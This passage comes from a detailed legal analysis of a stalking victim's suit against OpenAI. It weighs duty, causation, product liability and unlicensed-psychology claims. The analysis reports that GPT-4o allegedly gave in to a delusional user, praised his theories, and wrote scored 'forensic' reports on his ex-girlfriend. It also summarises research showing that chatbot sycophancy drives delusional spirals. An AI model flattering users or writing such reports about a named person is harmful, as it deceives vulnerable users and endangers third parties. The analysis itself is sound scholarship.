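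An older case, *Weirum v. RKO General, Inc.* (1975), is closer to her facts, though her lawyers did not cite it in the emergency application. Justice Mosk wrote the opinion for a unanimous court. The case concerned KHJ, a Los Angeles radio station with a large teenage audience. In July 1970, KHJ sent a disc jockey around the area in a red car and broadcast where he was going, offering cash to the first listener to find him and meet a condition. Two teenagers who had missed one prize chased him toward the next stop at up to 80 miles an hour. One of them forced another car onto the highway divider, killing the driver. His family won $300,000 from KHJ and one of the teenagers, and KHJ appealed.

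KHJ had no relationship with the dead man and did not employ the teenagers, but Mosk held that the rule about special relationships did not apply because the station had created the risk with its contest. He reasoned that the teenagers' recklessness was the hazard that made the broadcast negligent. The lack of earlier injuries did not excuse KHJ, whose disc jockey had already noticed cars following him from stop to stop.

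*Weirum* therefore supports the basic idea of Doe's design theory, that a company can owe a duty to a stranger for what its words lead someone else to do. The court also rejected KHJ's free speech defense, though OpenAI would raise that defense on different facts. But KHJ set the goal and urged its listeners to race for it. Mosk contrasted this with ordinary commerce, such as a store's limited-stock sale, where any rush is incidental. OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT is more like the sale, because it is a general tool that someone misused. Doe needs evidence that GPT-4o encouraged the harassment rather than merely carrying out instructions. Edelson PC alleges that GPT-4o called the user's obscene insults to her a "strategic move", and one report ended with an offer to prepare a version for distribution. Two remarks are weak support for a comparison with a day of broadcasts, but the chat logs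 could make the comparison much stronger or defeat it.

### Therapists, chatbots and the duty to protect

If OpenAI only failed to protect Doe, her best-known precedent is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 California Supreme Court decision. Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his doctors that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They notified the campus police, who found him rational and released him when he promised to stay away from her. He then killed her, and her parents sued. The court held that a therapist who concludes, or should conclude, that a patient is likely to attack an identifiable person must take reasonable care to protect that person. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, by the law professor Anat Lior (2026), describes the case and considers whether this rule should cover AI companies.

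In 1985 the legislature passed Civil Code section 43.92, which is narrower than the decision, although Lior describes it as a codification. The statute shields psychotherapists from liability unless the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. A 2013 amendment changed the duty from "warn and protect" to "protect". A therapist satisfies it by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. By Lior's count, 29 states now require therapists to warn or protect, and another 17 allow but do not require them to disclose threats.

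Even a therapist's duty might not have covered Doe. The threats she describes came after her November 13 report, which did not mention any threats. A psychotherapist who knew only what was in her email would probably have had no duty under the statute. Doe would need to show that the user threatened her in his chats, and the only hint of that is the unexplained title "Violence list expansion".

Lior favors a narrow duty for AI companies. They may have special knowledge that a user is dangerous, as Poddar's doctors had about him. They also owe users less confidentiality than therapists owe patients, so a warning would breach less trust. This duty would let courts judge how people at the company responded to warning signs without first deciding whether a chatbot is a product. Her main example is the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had suspended the shooter's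 account eight months earlier and decided not to tell the police.

Lior also sets out the difficulties. Predicting violence is hard even for trained therapists, and a company's moderators are not clinicians. A therapist sees a limited number of patients, while an AI company has access to the conversations of millions of people, many of whom use violent language but will never hurt anyone. A broad duty could produce many false alarms and encourage companies to watch their users more closely and pass sensitive conversations to governments. It could also give companies a reason to stop monitoring, since they cannot act on threats they do not know about, although Lior expects courts to reject willful blindness. As a compromise, she proposes limiting the duty to conversations that automated systems flag.

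Doe's case shows the weakness of that compromise. OpenAI's system flagged the user, but possibly by mistake, because of his writing about aerosols and breathing. If the law had required OpenAI to alert the police on August 28, it might have reported a man for an eccentric theory of sleep apnea. The single flag, which OpenAI withdrew a day later, is also much weaker evidence than the record in *Gavalas v. Google*, another suit Lior discusses. In that case, a father alleges that Google's systems flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks.

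The objection about clinical judgment applies with much less force to Doe's November report. She reported misuse that was already under way, so she was not asking OpenAI to predict anything. A moderator with no psychological training could have checked the account. Her case for an investigation is therefore stronger than her case for a warning, and *Tarasoff* helps her mainly by showing that a duty can extend to someone outside the relationship.

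### Whether OpenAI "entrusted" ChatGPT to the user

Doe would not need a special relationship for a negligent entrustment claim, because supplying something is an act. Typical cases involve cars and guns. The traditional rule appears in section 390 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. It makes the supplier of a chattel, meaning a movable physical object, liable if he knows or has reason to know that the recipient is likely to use it in a way that creates an unreasonable risk of physical harm.

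A ChatGPT account does not fit this rule well. The user never possessed the model, which stayed on OpenAI's servers while he typed prompts and received text. Neither the complaint nor the emergency application cites a decision that extends entrustment to an online service. The rule's reference to physical harm is another obstacle because Doe's main injuries are emotional and reputational.

Doe can respond that the reason for the rule still applies. We blame an owner who lends his car to a drunk friend because he could have kept the keys. OpenAI can suspend or restrict an account at any time, whereas a gun shop cannot take back a gun after the sale. On this view, OpenAI supplied ChatGPT to the user again each time it answered him, so leaving his account open after November 13 was a series of acts.

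But the power to revoke access cannot be enough on its own. The user's phone and email providers could presumably have cut him off too, and it would be strange to hold them liable for voicemails they knew nothing about. Kruger discusses a helpful comparison in *Brown*. Car owners are not ordinarily liable when a thief takes a car and hurts someone with it. But in *Palma v. U.S. Industrial Fasteners*, a company increased the risk that someone would misuse a commercial truck by leaving it unsecured in a high-crime area. The company's control over the truck mattered because the company should have recognized the danger.

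This limits the claim against OpenAI by date. Doe alleges no specific warning about the user before OpenAI's own flag in late August, so entrustment is unlikely to cover the reports he made earlier in 2025. From late August until mid-November, OpenAI knew about the weapons flag, which was little evidence of whether he would harass an ex-girlfriend, and had received his strange emails, one with a link to a report about her. After November 13, it had a description of the exact misuse.

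OpenAI can also cite *Castaneda v. Olsher*, another case that Kruger discusses. A man injured in a gang-related shooting at his mobile home park sued the landlord. The court declined to require landlords to turn away people they believed to be gang members, because landlords would discriminate by race, dress and reputation, and the screening probably would not prevent such shootings. A duty to refuse chatbots to people who seem unstable would similarly lead to discrimination against people with mental illness. The comparison is weaker if the duty depends on reported misuse, because the company would then be judging what someone did with its product.

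### August 29 and November 13 compared

The *Rowland* factors lead to different results for OpenAI's two decisions. The relevant category for the August 29 decision is companies that restore an account after banning it as dangerous. The category for the November 13 decision is companies that leave an account open after a named victim reports that its owner is using it to harass her.

| Factor | August 29: OpenAI restores the account | November 13: Doe reports the user |
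|---|---|---|
| Foreseeability | Weak unless a reviewer saw the reports about Doe; the flag concerned weapons | Strong for more harassment, weaker for violence, since she reported no threat |
| Certainty of injury | Depends on what he did with the account afterward | Distress already present when she wrote |
| Closeness of connection | Uncertain; no exhibit proves that he made new reports after this date | Close for any later reports, distant for voicemails and texts |
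| Moral blame | Low if the flag was a mistake | Higher; OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" |
| Preventing future harm | More careful appeals, but perhaps fewer corrections of wrongful bans | Faster investigation of victims' reports |
| Burden and consequences | Modest, since the company is already reviewing the account | Potentially large, with many reports to check, some of them malicious |
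| Insurance | No evidence yet | No evidence yet |

Doe's foreseeability argument is stronger from November 13, when she told OpenAI about the danger the user posed to her. On August 29, OpenAI had a weapons flag but would have had to infer that danger, presumably by reading his chats.

The factors can only limit a duty that already exists, which is a difficulty for Doe. Her argument for a duty is stronger for August, when OpenAI restored the account, because restoring an account is plainly an act. OpenAI could respond that it only put the user back where he had been two days earlier and added no new risk. That response is weak if the ban was justified, because he was less able to harm Doe with ChatGPT while he was locked out. It is much stronger if the ban was an error, because a company that corrects its own mistake should not be worse off than one that never made it.

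As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, the company took no action on the account in November. Doe's most promising argument is that this inaction was part of OpenAI's conduct as a whole, or that OpenAI kept supplying ChatGPT to a man it now had reason to think was dangerous. If a judge accepts either version, they could find that OpenAI owed her a duty even without a special relationship. But if the judge sees only a failure to answer a stranger's request for help, they could dismiss this part of the claim, even though it contains her best evidence of what OpenAI knew.

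The parties will also dispute how much a duty would burden companies. Edelson PC argues that suspending one account places no burden on OpenAI and that the company does it routinely. Both points are fair, but the *Rowland* factor concerns the whole category of cases. A company would need enough staff to investigate credible reports, and some stalkers would file false ones to get their victims banned. OpenAI's February 26, 2026 letter to the Canadian government, sent after Tumbler Ridge, gives Doe's lawyers a better argument. In it, the company promised to strengthen its procedure for referring cases to the police and to prioritize identifying the highest-risk offenders. That promise will make it harder for OpenAI to call such work impossible, though the letter came three months after Doe's report and does not prove what the company could do in November.

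### Causation through the user's crimes

Even if OpenAI owed Doe a duty and breached it, she must still show that the breach caused injuries that another person chose to inflict. The law is fairly favorable to her on this point. In *Lugtu*, the Highway Patrol argued that the truck driver's carelessness was a superseding cause, meaning a later event that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of responsibility. George rejected the argument. When a defendant is negligent because it exposed someone to the risk of other people's conduct, that conduct cannot relieve the defendant of responsibility. A later act is a superseding cause only if it produces harm so far beyond the foreseeable risk that holding the defendant responsible would be unfair.

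By that standard, reports that the user made and circulated after November 13 should not break the chain of causation, because Doe had warned OpenAI about exactly that. The death threats are less clearly foreseeable, but Doe had written that his stalking was becoming "more extreme and unpredictable", which supports an argument that they were. The alleged bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon are further from what she described, and neither filing connects them to an injury to her.

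The harder, factual question is what would have gone differently if OpenAI had acted, because Doe has to prove that its negligence was a substantial factor in her harm. A warning to the public about delusions would probably have had little effect on a man who wrote that he knew "zero" people qualified to judge his work. A ban in August would have stopped him from making new reports with that account, but not from sending the ones he had saved or opening an account with another chatbot. By November he had believed in his discovery for months, so losing ChatGPT might not have changed his mind about Doe.

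Edelson PC also argues that the reinstatement emboldened the user. OpenAI told him that it had "incorrectly deactivated" his account, which supposedly confirmed his belief that he was right and everyone else was wrong. This is plausible, but over the following days he sent emails complaining and demanding compensation, which suggest a different mood. A permanent ban might have made him feel even more persecuted.

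The account records from November 13 to his arrest in January would resolve much of this. If he was still using ChatGPT to write about Doe then, she can link OpenAI's inaction to specific documents and perhaps to the threats. If he had stopped using it, or used it only for his papers on breathing, the November claim would probably fail on causation, even if OpenAI clearly owed her a duty.

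## The product claims: whether GPT-4o was defectively designed to "never say no"

To win her two strict liability claims, Doe has to prove that ChatGPT was defective, in its design or for lack of warnings, and that the defect harmed her. She does not have to prove that OpenAI owed her a duty of care or behaved carelessly. Edelson PC's complaint opens with the design theory, alleging that OpenAI "designed GPT-4o to never say no". It alleges that OpenAI removed earlier safeguards to keep users talking, leaving a chatbot that accepted whatever a delusional man told it.

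### Whether a stranger can sue, and whether ChatGPT is a product

California has let bystanders bring strict liability claims since 1969. In *Elmore v. American Motors*, a car's drive shaft allegedly came loose, and the car swerved into an oncoming car. The California Supreme Court allowed the people in the other car to sue the manufacturer, although they had bought nothing from it. The court reasoned that bystanders deserve, if anything, more protection than buyers, because they have no chance to inspect the car or choose a reputable maker.

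The rule covers bystanders whose injuries the maker could reasonably foresee. OpenAI would struggle to call harassment unforeseeable when its Usage Policies banned it. But the injuries in *Elmore* were accidental, whereas Doe's ex-boyfriend targeted her deliberately, and OpenAI will use that difference to dispute causation. Doe also has no physical injury, which product claims generally require, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* points out.

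Strict liability applies only to products, and courts disagree about whether software is one. The leading case for OpenAI is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two mushroom pickers relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court applying California law rejected their product claim against the publisher, reasoning that a physical book is a product but the ideas in it are not. The court said aeronautical charts were different because pilots use them much like an instrument, and it suggested that software that fails to work as designed might also be a product. OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT's answers are like the encyclopedia because any harm came from their content.

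Doe's best precedent is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a mother sued over chatbots that her 14-year-old son had talked to before his suicide. Judge Anne Conway, of a federal trial court in Florida, let the product claims proceed only where they concerned defects in the app, not ideas or expression within it. Two California judges had reached different results about social media in 2023. In federal court, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers considered each feature separately and treated some as products. In state court in Los Angeles, Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected the strict liability claims because she did not consider the platforms products, but let a negligence claim continue.

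None of these rulings binds the San Francisco court. Kuhl's may be the most persuasive because she is a state judge applying state law. If the court follows her, Doe would lose both strict liability claims but could still pursue negligence.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) calls ChatGPT a product, defining a user as someone using "a product made by OpenAI (e.g., ChatGPT)" or an application built on OpenAI's models. This helps Doe only slightly, since banks and insurers also call their services products.

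Conway's distinction creates a problem for Doe. Her sycophancy allegation concerns how OpenAI trained the model, so it looks like a claim about the app, but the training is connected to her injuries only through the user's state of mind. The reports are much more closely connected to her injuries, but their content hurt her, which makes them more like the mushroom encyclopedia. Her best response is probably to challenge the function, by arguing that OpenAI sold a tool that would score and diagnose a named private person on request, whatever the result.

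### The alleged removal of safeguards

Doe's lawyers, Edelson PC, begin the design history with OpenAI's July 2022 guidelines, which allegedly directed ChatGPT to refuse requests involving harassment, violence and self-harm with "I can't answer that", and to reject false premises. The allegation about refusals is well supported. When OpenAI published some of the guidelines, Kopytoff (2023), in *‘I can’t answer that’*, reported the same refusal and instructions to decline content that promotes violence. Neither he nor OpenAI's accompanying post, *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), mentioned a rule about false premises. Doe's lawyers quote the refusal but only paraphrase this rule. They will need its exact wording, because if it concerned only trick questions, it might not have covered a man who claimed to have solved sleep apnea.

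OpenAI wrote guidelines for the human reviewers who rated the model's answers during training. It compared this process to training a dog, since the model learns from feedback and isn't programmed response by response. Deleting a guideline therefore changes the product less directly than taking the guard off a saw, so Doe has to show that the deletion affected the model's behavior.

In the same post, published in February 2023, 15 months before it released GPT-4o, OpenAI warned that too much customization risked creating "sycophantic AIs that mindlessly amplify people's existing beliefs". Doe's lawyers overlook this warning, although it describes the danger at the center of her case.

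#### The May 2024 Model Spec

OpenAI published its first Model Spec five days before it announced GPT-4o. Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI used the document to drop the earlier refusals and tell its models to keep conversations going, even about mental health, and to "not change or quit the conversation". The quoted words appear in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), but in a passage specifically about mental health, where OpenAI also told the model to encourage people to seek support and to give them crisis resources. OpenAI kept refusals for other subjects, including crime, self-harm and private information about individuals.

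The timing is also a problem for Doe because OpenAI wrote that it had "not yet used" the document in its current form, although parts of it came from guidance already used in training. The document is good evidence of how OpenAI wanted its models to behave, but weaker evidence of how OpenAI had trained GPT-4o.

The passage headed "Don't try to change anyone's mind" helps her more. In it, OpenAI gave the example of a user who insists that the Earth is flat. The model should first mention the scientific consensus and, if the user persists, reply that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs. OpenAI marked a firm correction as the wrong answer. In *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), it asked for feedback on this principle in particular because it was unsure how far a model should go to avoid reinforcing misinformation.

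This resembles the user's account of a chatbot that first contradicted him and later gave in. But the model in OpenAI's example ends by declining to argue. It does not call the flat-Earth theory a breakthrough, which is the kind of praise Doe alleges.

#### The February 2025 revision

Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI then weakened the rules further by removing suicide and self-harm from its "disallowed-content category". This is misleading because OpenAI put the self-harm rule under a heading about risky situations but still told the model that it "must not encourage or enable self-harm". It also gave the rule "platform" authority, the highest of four levels, so neither users nor developers can override it. The quotation "never change or quit the conversation" is accurate and slightly stronger than the 2024 wording, but it too covers only conversations about mental health.

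Doe's lawyers, Edelson PC, leave out a section of the revision titled "Don't be sycophantic". There, OpenAI told the model not to change its position solely to agree with a user, and to give constructive criticism when people ask about their work. OpenAI also told it to base answers to factual questions, such as the shape of the Earth, on evidence. The revision was therefore stricter about false premises than the 2024 version, the opposite of what the lawyers allege.

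OpenAI also admitted that its models did not yet fully follow the document. The document's section on sycophancy undermines the claim that OpenAI meant GPT-4o to flatter people, but it is a poor defense in a strict liability case if the model flattered them anyway.

Two other passages fit Doe's facts better than the ones her lawyers quote. The rule against harassing individuals had only "user" authority, and OpenAI told the model to follow it "unless explicitly instructed" otherwise in a context that broke no other rule. Although OpenAI's example is harmless (a professor asks for jokes at his own expense), the company gave this rule less force than its rule on self-harm.

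In the second passage, OpenAI told the model to comply with limited requests to translate, classify or encode content that the user supplies, even if the output would otherwise be off limits as restricted or sensitive. OpenAI reasoned that many other tools can do the same job. Edelson PC complains that no safeguard stopped the user from encoding his message to Doe's family in Base64. If ChatGPT did encode the message, this exception may be the reason.

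#### Memory and the admissions of 2025

Edelson PC adds that memory across conversations and a more humanlike style deepened users' attachment to GPT-4o. A model that retains a user's theories could plausibly reinforce them more effectively. But the complaint does not allege that this user had memory switched on. The "thousands of hours" of input he described could mean that the model retained his earlier conversations or that he kept pasting in the same material.

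The allegation about the faulty April 2025 update is fair. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This supports Doe's theory that training for immediate approval can produce a model that is bad for people over months. However, OpenAI was explaining an update it withdrew within days.

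The complaint quotes OpenAI's August 2025 statements more selectively. It quotes OpenAI's acknowledgment that GPT-4o "fell short" in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency, but OpenAI wrote that there had been "instances" of this and called them rare. The complaint also quotes an admission that safeguards could become "less reliable in long interactions", which matters more for a man who claimed thousands of hours of use. On August 26, two days before it banned him, the company wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it sometimes encountered people in serious mental and emotional distress.

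Rare failures can still affect many people. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 percent of users showed signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, according to Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025). With a billion users, that would be 700,000 people a week. The estimate doesn't measure how many of them ChatGPT made worse, but it suggests that OpenAI had to design for users like Doe's ex-boyfriend.

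"Never say no" is an exaggeration. By the user's own account, ChatGPT at first told him that something was wrong with him. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that GPT-4o gave in too easily when a user persisted.

### What research shows about sycophancy and delusion

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) examines whether that kind of agreement can produce a delusion, using a computer simulation rather than tests of people or real chatbots. The simulated user reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence.

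She starts out undecided between a true statement and a false one, for example about whether vaccines are safe. Each round of conversation then has four steps:

1. She voices an opinion, choosing between the two statements at random in proportion to how likely she thinks each is.
2. The chatbot privately receives two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60 percent chance of pointing to the truth.
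3. It reports one of them. An impartial chatbot picks at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic chatbot gives whatever answer most strengthens the opinion she just voiced, even if it has to make something up.
4. She updates her belief, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

Each answer multiplies or divides her odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The researchers counted a spiral as "catastrophic" when she became at least 99 percent sure of the false statement, which means odds of at least 99 to 1. She reaches that point once answers favoring the false statement outnumber the others by 12, since 1.5 to the power of 11 is about 86 and to the power of 12 about 130. This will rarely happen with an impartial chatbot but is much more likely with a sycophantic one, because each answer that supports the false statement makes her more likely to voice it again, and the chatbot then supports it again.

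The team ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 levels of sycophancy, from never to always. Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot but occurred in half of all conversations with one that was always sycophantic. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in 10 percent of its answers caused significantly more spirals than an impartial one. The researchers cite measured sycophancy rates of 50 to 70 percent in a range of leading models from 2025. A chatbot that made things up at random, without trying to please the user, caused fewer spirals at every level, which suggests that the flattery itself caused some of the spirals.

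The researchers then tried two remedies. First, they forced the chatbot to report only true evidence. This reduced spirals but did not eliminate them, because the chatbot could still choose the facts that suited the user. Second, they modeled a user who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to estimate how often it was. She spiraled much less often, but when the rate of sycophancy was between 10 and 50 percent, she still spiraled significantly more than with an impartial chatbot. At higher rates, she noticed the flattery and discounted it.

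This helps Doe answer OpenAI's likely argument that only someone already ill would believe a chatbot's flattery. If a perfect reasoner can spiral, the user's illness need not be the whole explanation. The simulation also supports her claim that the danger is hard for ordinary people to spot.

However, the simulation cannot show what happened to this man. Its user has no illness and no prior opinion, while the man may have feared for his life since 2022. He also described a chatbot that disagreed with him and later gave in, but the simulated one is equally sycophantic throughout. Finally, the simulation measures belief in a single yes-or-no statement, so it cannot explain why someone who believes he has solved sleep apnea would harass his ex-girlfriend.

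Evidence about real people is suggestive but limited in other ways. Chandra and colleagues cite almost 300 cases, documented by the Human Line Project, in which people became highly confident of outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots. These cases have no comparison group, so nobody can tell how many of the people would have developed delusions anyway. The research helps Doe argue general causation, which is whether a product can cause this kind of harm. To prove specific causation, which is whether ChatGPT harmed her, she needs the chat logs, the user's medical history and probably a psychiatrist's testimony.

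### California's two tests for a defective design

The California Supreme Court set out the tests in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). A construction worker had jumped from a loader as its load shifted, and falling lumber hit him. He argued that the loader should have had outriggers, a seat belt and a roll bar, among other things. The court held that a plaintiff can prove a design defect in either of two ways:

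- *Consumer expectations*: the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone used it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way.
- *Risk and benefit*: the design caused the injury, and the maker fails to prove that the benefits of the design outweigh its risks.

In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the court limited the first test to cases where people know from ordinary experience how safe a product should be. Jurors know that a car should not explode at a stoplight, but not how its frame should bend in a particular collision. Doe's lawyers argue that nobody expects a helpful, safe tool to reinforce delusions. OpenAI can reply that people had used chatbots for less than three years by the summer of 2025, and that how a language model should respond to a possibly delusional user is a technical question.

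Doe's argument under this test is stronger for the delusions than for the reports. Most people would probably be surprised that ChatGPT had scored a man "level 10 in sanity" after he argued with it for long enough. They might be less surprised that it wrote a nasty report about an ex-girlfriend when he asked for one, because they expect it to do what they ask.

The second test suits her better because once she shows that the design caused her injury, OpenAI has the burden of justifying the design. The reports are her easiest starting point, since ChatGPT wrote them. But she still has to separate the design from the user's instructions. The scores, the "Strict Mode" label and the invented citation style look much worse for OpenAI if GPT-4o added them unprompted than if he asked for each one.

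*Barker* lists five considerations for weighing risk against benefit: how serious the danger is, how likely it is, whether a safer design was feasible, what that design would cost, and what disadvantages it would have for the product and its users. The parties will probably argue mostly about the last three.

### The safer designs Doe proposes

Edelson PC proposes several alternatives and reasonably argues that OpenAI already used similar protections elsewhere, such as for copyright. In the 2024 Model Spec, OpenAI told the model to refuse to print a copyrighted book even when a developer had authorized it to do so. But a model turning down one request is not evidence that OpenAI could reliably recognize paranoia and end a conversation because of it.

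| Proposed design | What it might have prevented | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Reject false premises | Praise for the sleep apnea "breakthrough" | The model cannot check private claims about a breakup |
| Refuse to characterize real, named people | The reports about Doe | Would also block biographies, references and advice about a difficult partner; he could leave out her name |
| Flag or end conversations that show paranoia or fixation | Months of validation | Could cut off people in crisis; he could start a new conversation |
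| Restrict access for dangerous users | Any reports he made after August 2025 | Mostly about how OpenAI ran the service, including the decision to reinstate him |

The second proposal would be more convincing if it were narrower and required the model only to refuse to give an identifiable private person a clinical-style diagnosis or a score for their character. People could still ask for advice about an ex-partner or write about a politician. This would also be a small change for OpenAI, because its Usage Policies already prohibited evaluating or classifying people by their social behavior or personal traits. The user might have evaded the refusal by changing Doe's name, but he would then have had to put her real name back into each report before he could use it to humiliate her.

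OpenAI's later work also helps Doe argue that a safer design was feasible. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had written detailed guides to good and bad responses in sensitive conversations and trained its model on them. It said this had reduced undesired responses by 65 to 80 percent. The guides covered psychosis, mania, suicide, self-harm and unhealthy attachment to the model, so the result is good evidence that a safer response to delusional users was possible by then. It is weaker evidence for May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, and it has little bearing on the reports because the guides concerned danger to the user himself.

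The strict liability claim has a practical advantage over a negligence claim. California's rules of evidence generally bar plaintiffs from using a company's later safety improvements to prove negligence, so that companies are not afraid to make them. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that this bar does not apply to strict liability. Doe could therefore show a jury the October changes as evidence of a defect, as long as the court accepts that ChatGPT is a product.

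### What warning could have protected Doe

The failure-to-warn claim also has a causation problem. Doe has to show that a warning would have made a difference, but the complaint includes no proposed wording. Edelson PC alleges only that warnings would have enabled earlier intervention "by users, third parties, and Defendants themselves". OpenAI would not have needed a warning on its own product to learn about the risk.

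A warning would probably have had little effect on the user, who trusted ChatGPT more than any professional. Chandra and colleagues note that two well-known chatbot users, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but continued to spiral. They also review experiments in which some people became more skeptical when they noticed sycophancy, while others considered it valid or even welcomed it. The user seems more likely to have reacted in the second way.

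Doe told OpenAI in November 2025 that ChatGPT was feeding his delusions, so she knew of the danger by then. A maker generally has no duty to warn people of a danger they already know about. But an earlier, prominent warning that ChatGPT tends to side with whoever is typing might have kept her from sending him back to it in July with a prompt about his state of mind. She had sent him the same prompt before, though, so the warning would have had to reach her even earlier.

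A warning was most likely to help the people who received the reports. ChatGPT already carried a general reminder to check important facts, and the two attached reports have a banner about user-generated content. Doe's clients would not learn from either that a "forensic" score was based entirely on her ex-boyfriend's account. A sentence saying so in the body of each report could have limited the damage to her reputation. The ex-boyfriend could have deleted it, although he wrote that he was producing papers too fast to read them. The warning would not have stopped the voicemails or the threats.

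## The unfair competition claim, punitive damages and the changes to ChatGPT that Doe seeks

Doe's sixth claim, under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), could survive even if a judge decides that OpenAI owed her no duty of care and that ChatGPT is not a product. She needs to prove only that a business practice was unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. The claim is also the most natural basis for her broadest request, a court order that would change ChatGPT for everyone. But she cannot recover damages under the UCL, and she can sue under it only if she lost money or property.

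### Unlawful, unfair and fraudulent

A practice is "unlawful" under California's Unfair Competition Law if it breaks some other law, including many laws that otherwise only the state can enforce. Doe alleges that OpenAI's negligence, negligent entrustment and defective product all qualify, but that is doubtful. In *Klein v. Earth Elements* (1997), a case about contaminated pet food, a California appeals court held that strict product liability makes a company pay for harm but does not make selling the product illegal. OpenAI can make the same argument about negligence. Doe's better argument is that OpenAI practiced psychology without a license, which a statute forbids.

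California's appeals courts disagree about what "unfair" means when the plaintiff is not a competitor. Some weigh the harm of a practice against its usefulness, while others require that it violate a policy found in a specific law. Edelson PC pleads the weighing test, which resembles the risk-benefit test for design defects, except that Doe would have to prove that the harm outweighs the usefulness. Some research supports her. The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner's delusions* cites a study in *Science* that found that language models endorsed users 49 percent more often than people did, and that a single affirming answer made users up to 28 percent less willing to resolve a conflict. Those findings bear more on a bitter breakup than on psychosis, so they may help her more with the reports than with the sleep apnea delusion.

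The theory that OpenAI engaged in a "fraudulent" practice, meaning one likely to deceive the public, is the weakest of the three. Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, reliable and neutral without disclosing its tendency to validate delusions. However, the California Supreme Court held in *In re Tobacco II Cases* (2009) that a private plaintiff who sues over misleading statements must have relied on them herself. Doe does not allege that she did. She sent her ex-boyfriend back to ChatGPT with a prompt in July 2025, but she told him to use "the tool you trust", which suggests that she was appealing to his confidence in it.

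### Whether ChatGPT practiced psychology without a license

Business and Professions Code section 2903 bars unlicensed people from practicing psychology. Public.Law's *CA Bus & Prof Code Section 2903* reproduces the wording in force during the events of 2025, and California Legislature's *SB 775* has since changed only its pronouns and punctuation. The section has three parts:

- *The practice of psychology* means providing or offering a psychological service that applies psychological methods to understand, predict or influence behavior. It includes counseling, and creating or interpreting tests of personality, emotions and motivation.
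- *Applying those methods* includes assessment, diagnosis and treatment.
- *Psychotherapy* means using psychological methods "in a professional relationship" to help people function better or change harmful feelings and behavior.

Edelson PC makes two accusations under this section. One is that ChatGPT acted as the user's therapist. To support it, the firm quotes the definition of psychotherapy but leaves out the words "in a professional relationship". OpenAI will surely rely on those words, because the user paid for a software subscription and nothing in the exhibits suggests that OpenAI offered him therapy. Doe also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his delusions, which is the opposite of what psychotherapy should do. She can reply that a fake therapist who makes a patient worse has still practiced without a license, but that reply works only if there was a professional relationship.

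The other accusation, that ChatGPT evaluated Doe, fits the statute better. The scored report about her looks like a personality test, or at least an assessment, and those parts of the definition do not mention a professional relationship. The "level 10 in sanity" score that the user said he received could also count as an assessment.

OpenAI still has good responses. It can say that it only supplied a writing tool and that the user, who asked for the reports, was the one evaluating Doe. It can also argue that a definition this broad would cover magazine personality quizzes. Practicing without a license is a misdemeanor, and courts tend to read unclear criminal statutes narrowly. Doe's lawyers also describe the reports as imitations of psychology, so OpenAI could argue that the reports apply no psychological methods at all. That argument is unattractive, since licensing laws exist partly to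 stop people from selling shams.

If Doe won on this point, OpenAI could not solve the problem by applying for a license. According to LegalFina's *Section § 2900*, section 2907 of the same code bars corporations from practicing psychology, with an exception for psychologists' own professional corporations. OpenAI would have to stop whatever the court had called psychology, which might include helping millions of people who ask ChatGPT about anxiety or grief. A judge who foresees this may prefer a narrow reading of the statute.

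State lawmakers have not settled the question either. In 2025, a California Legislature analysis of AB 489 cited an official paper on what new rules AI psychotherapy might need. OpenAI can argue that nobody would have raised the question if section 2903 already banned AI psychotherapy. AB 489 took effect on January 1, 2026. Under the law, AI that poses as a licensed professional or uses protected titles counts as unlicensed practice, according to the California Board of Psychology's *Legislative Advisory*. The law came too late for the 2025 reports, and Edelson PC does not cite it. It might not have covered them even if it had been in force, because the attached report that names a co-author describes the co-author as an "Analytical AI Framework", not a psychologist.

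Legislators then tried to go further with SB 903, which would have barred companies from offering or advertising therapy by a companion chatbot, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis by the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee, noted continuing concern about chatbots that claim to be psychologists "despite recent legislation". Both houses passed the bill by wide margins, but the governor vetoed it on September 30, 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026). OpenAI can cite the failed bill as evidence that chatbot therapy remains legal. However, courts usually give failed bills little weight because legislators may propose a law only to clarify an existing rule.

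### Lost money, and what the UCL can give her

Since 2004, a private plaintiff has needed to show that she lost money or property because of the unfair practice. Emotional harm such as fear, humiliation or lost sleep does not count, however severe. In *Kwikset Corp. v. Superior Court* (2011), a case about shoppers who bought locks falsely labeled "Made in U.S.A.", the California Supreme Court held that even a small economic loss is enough.

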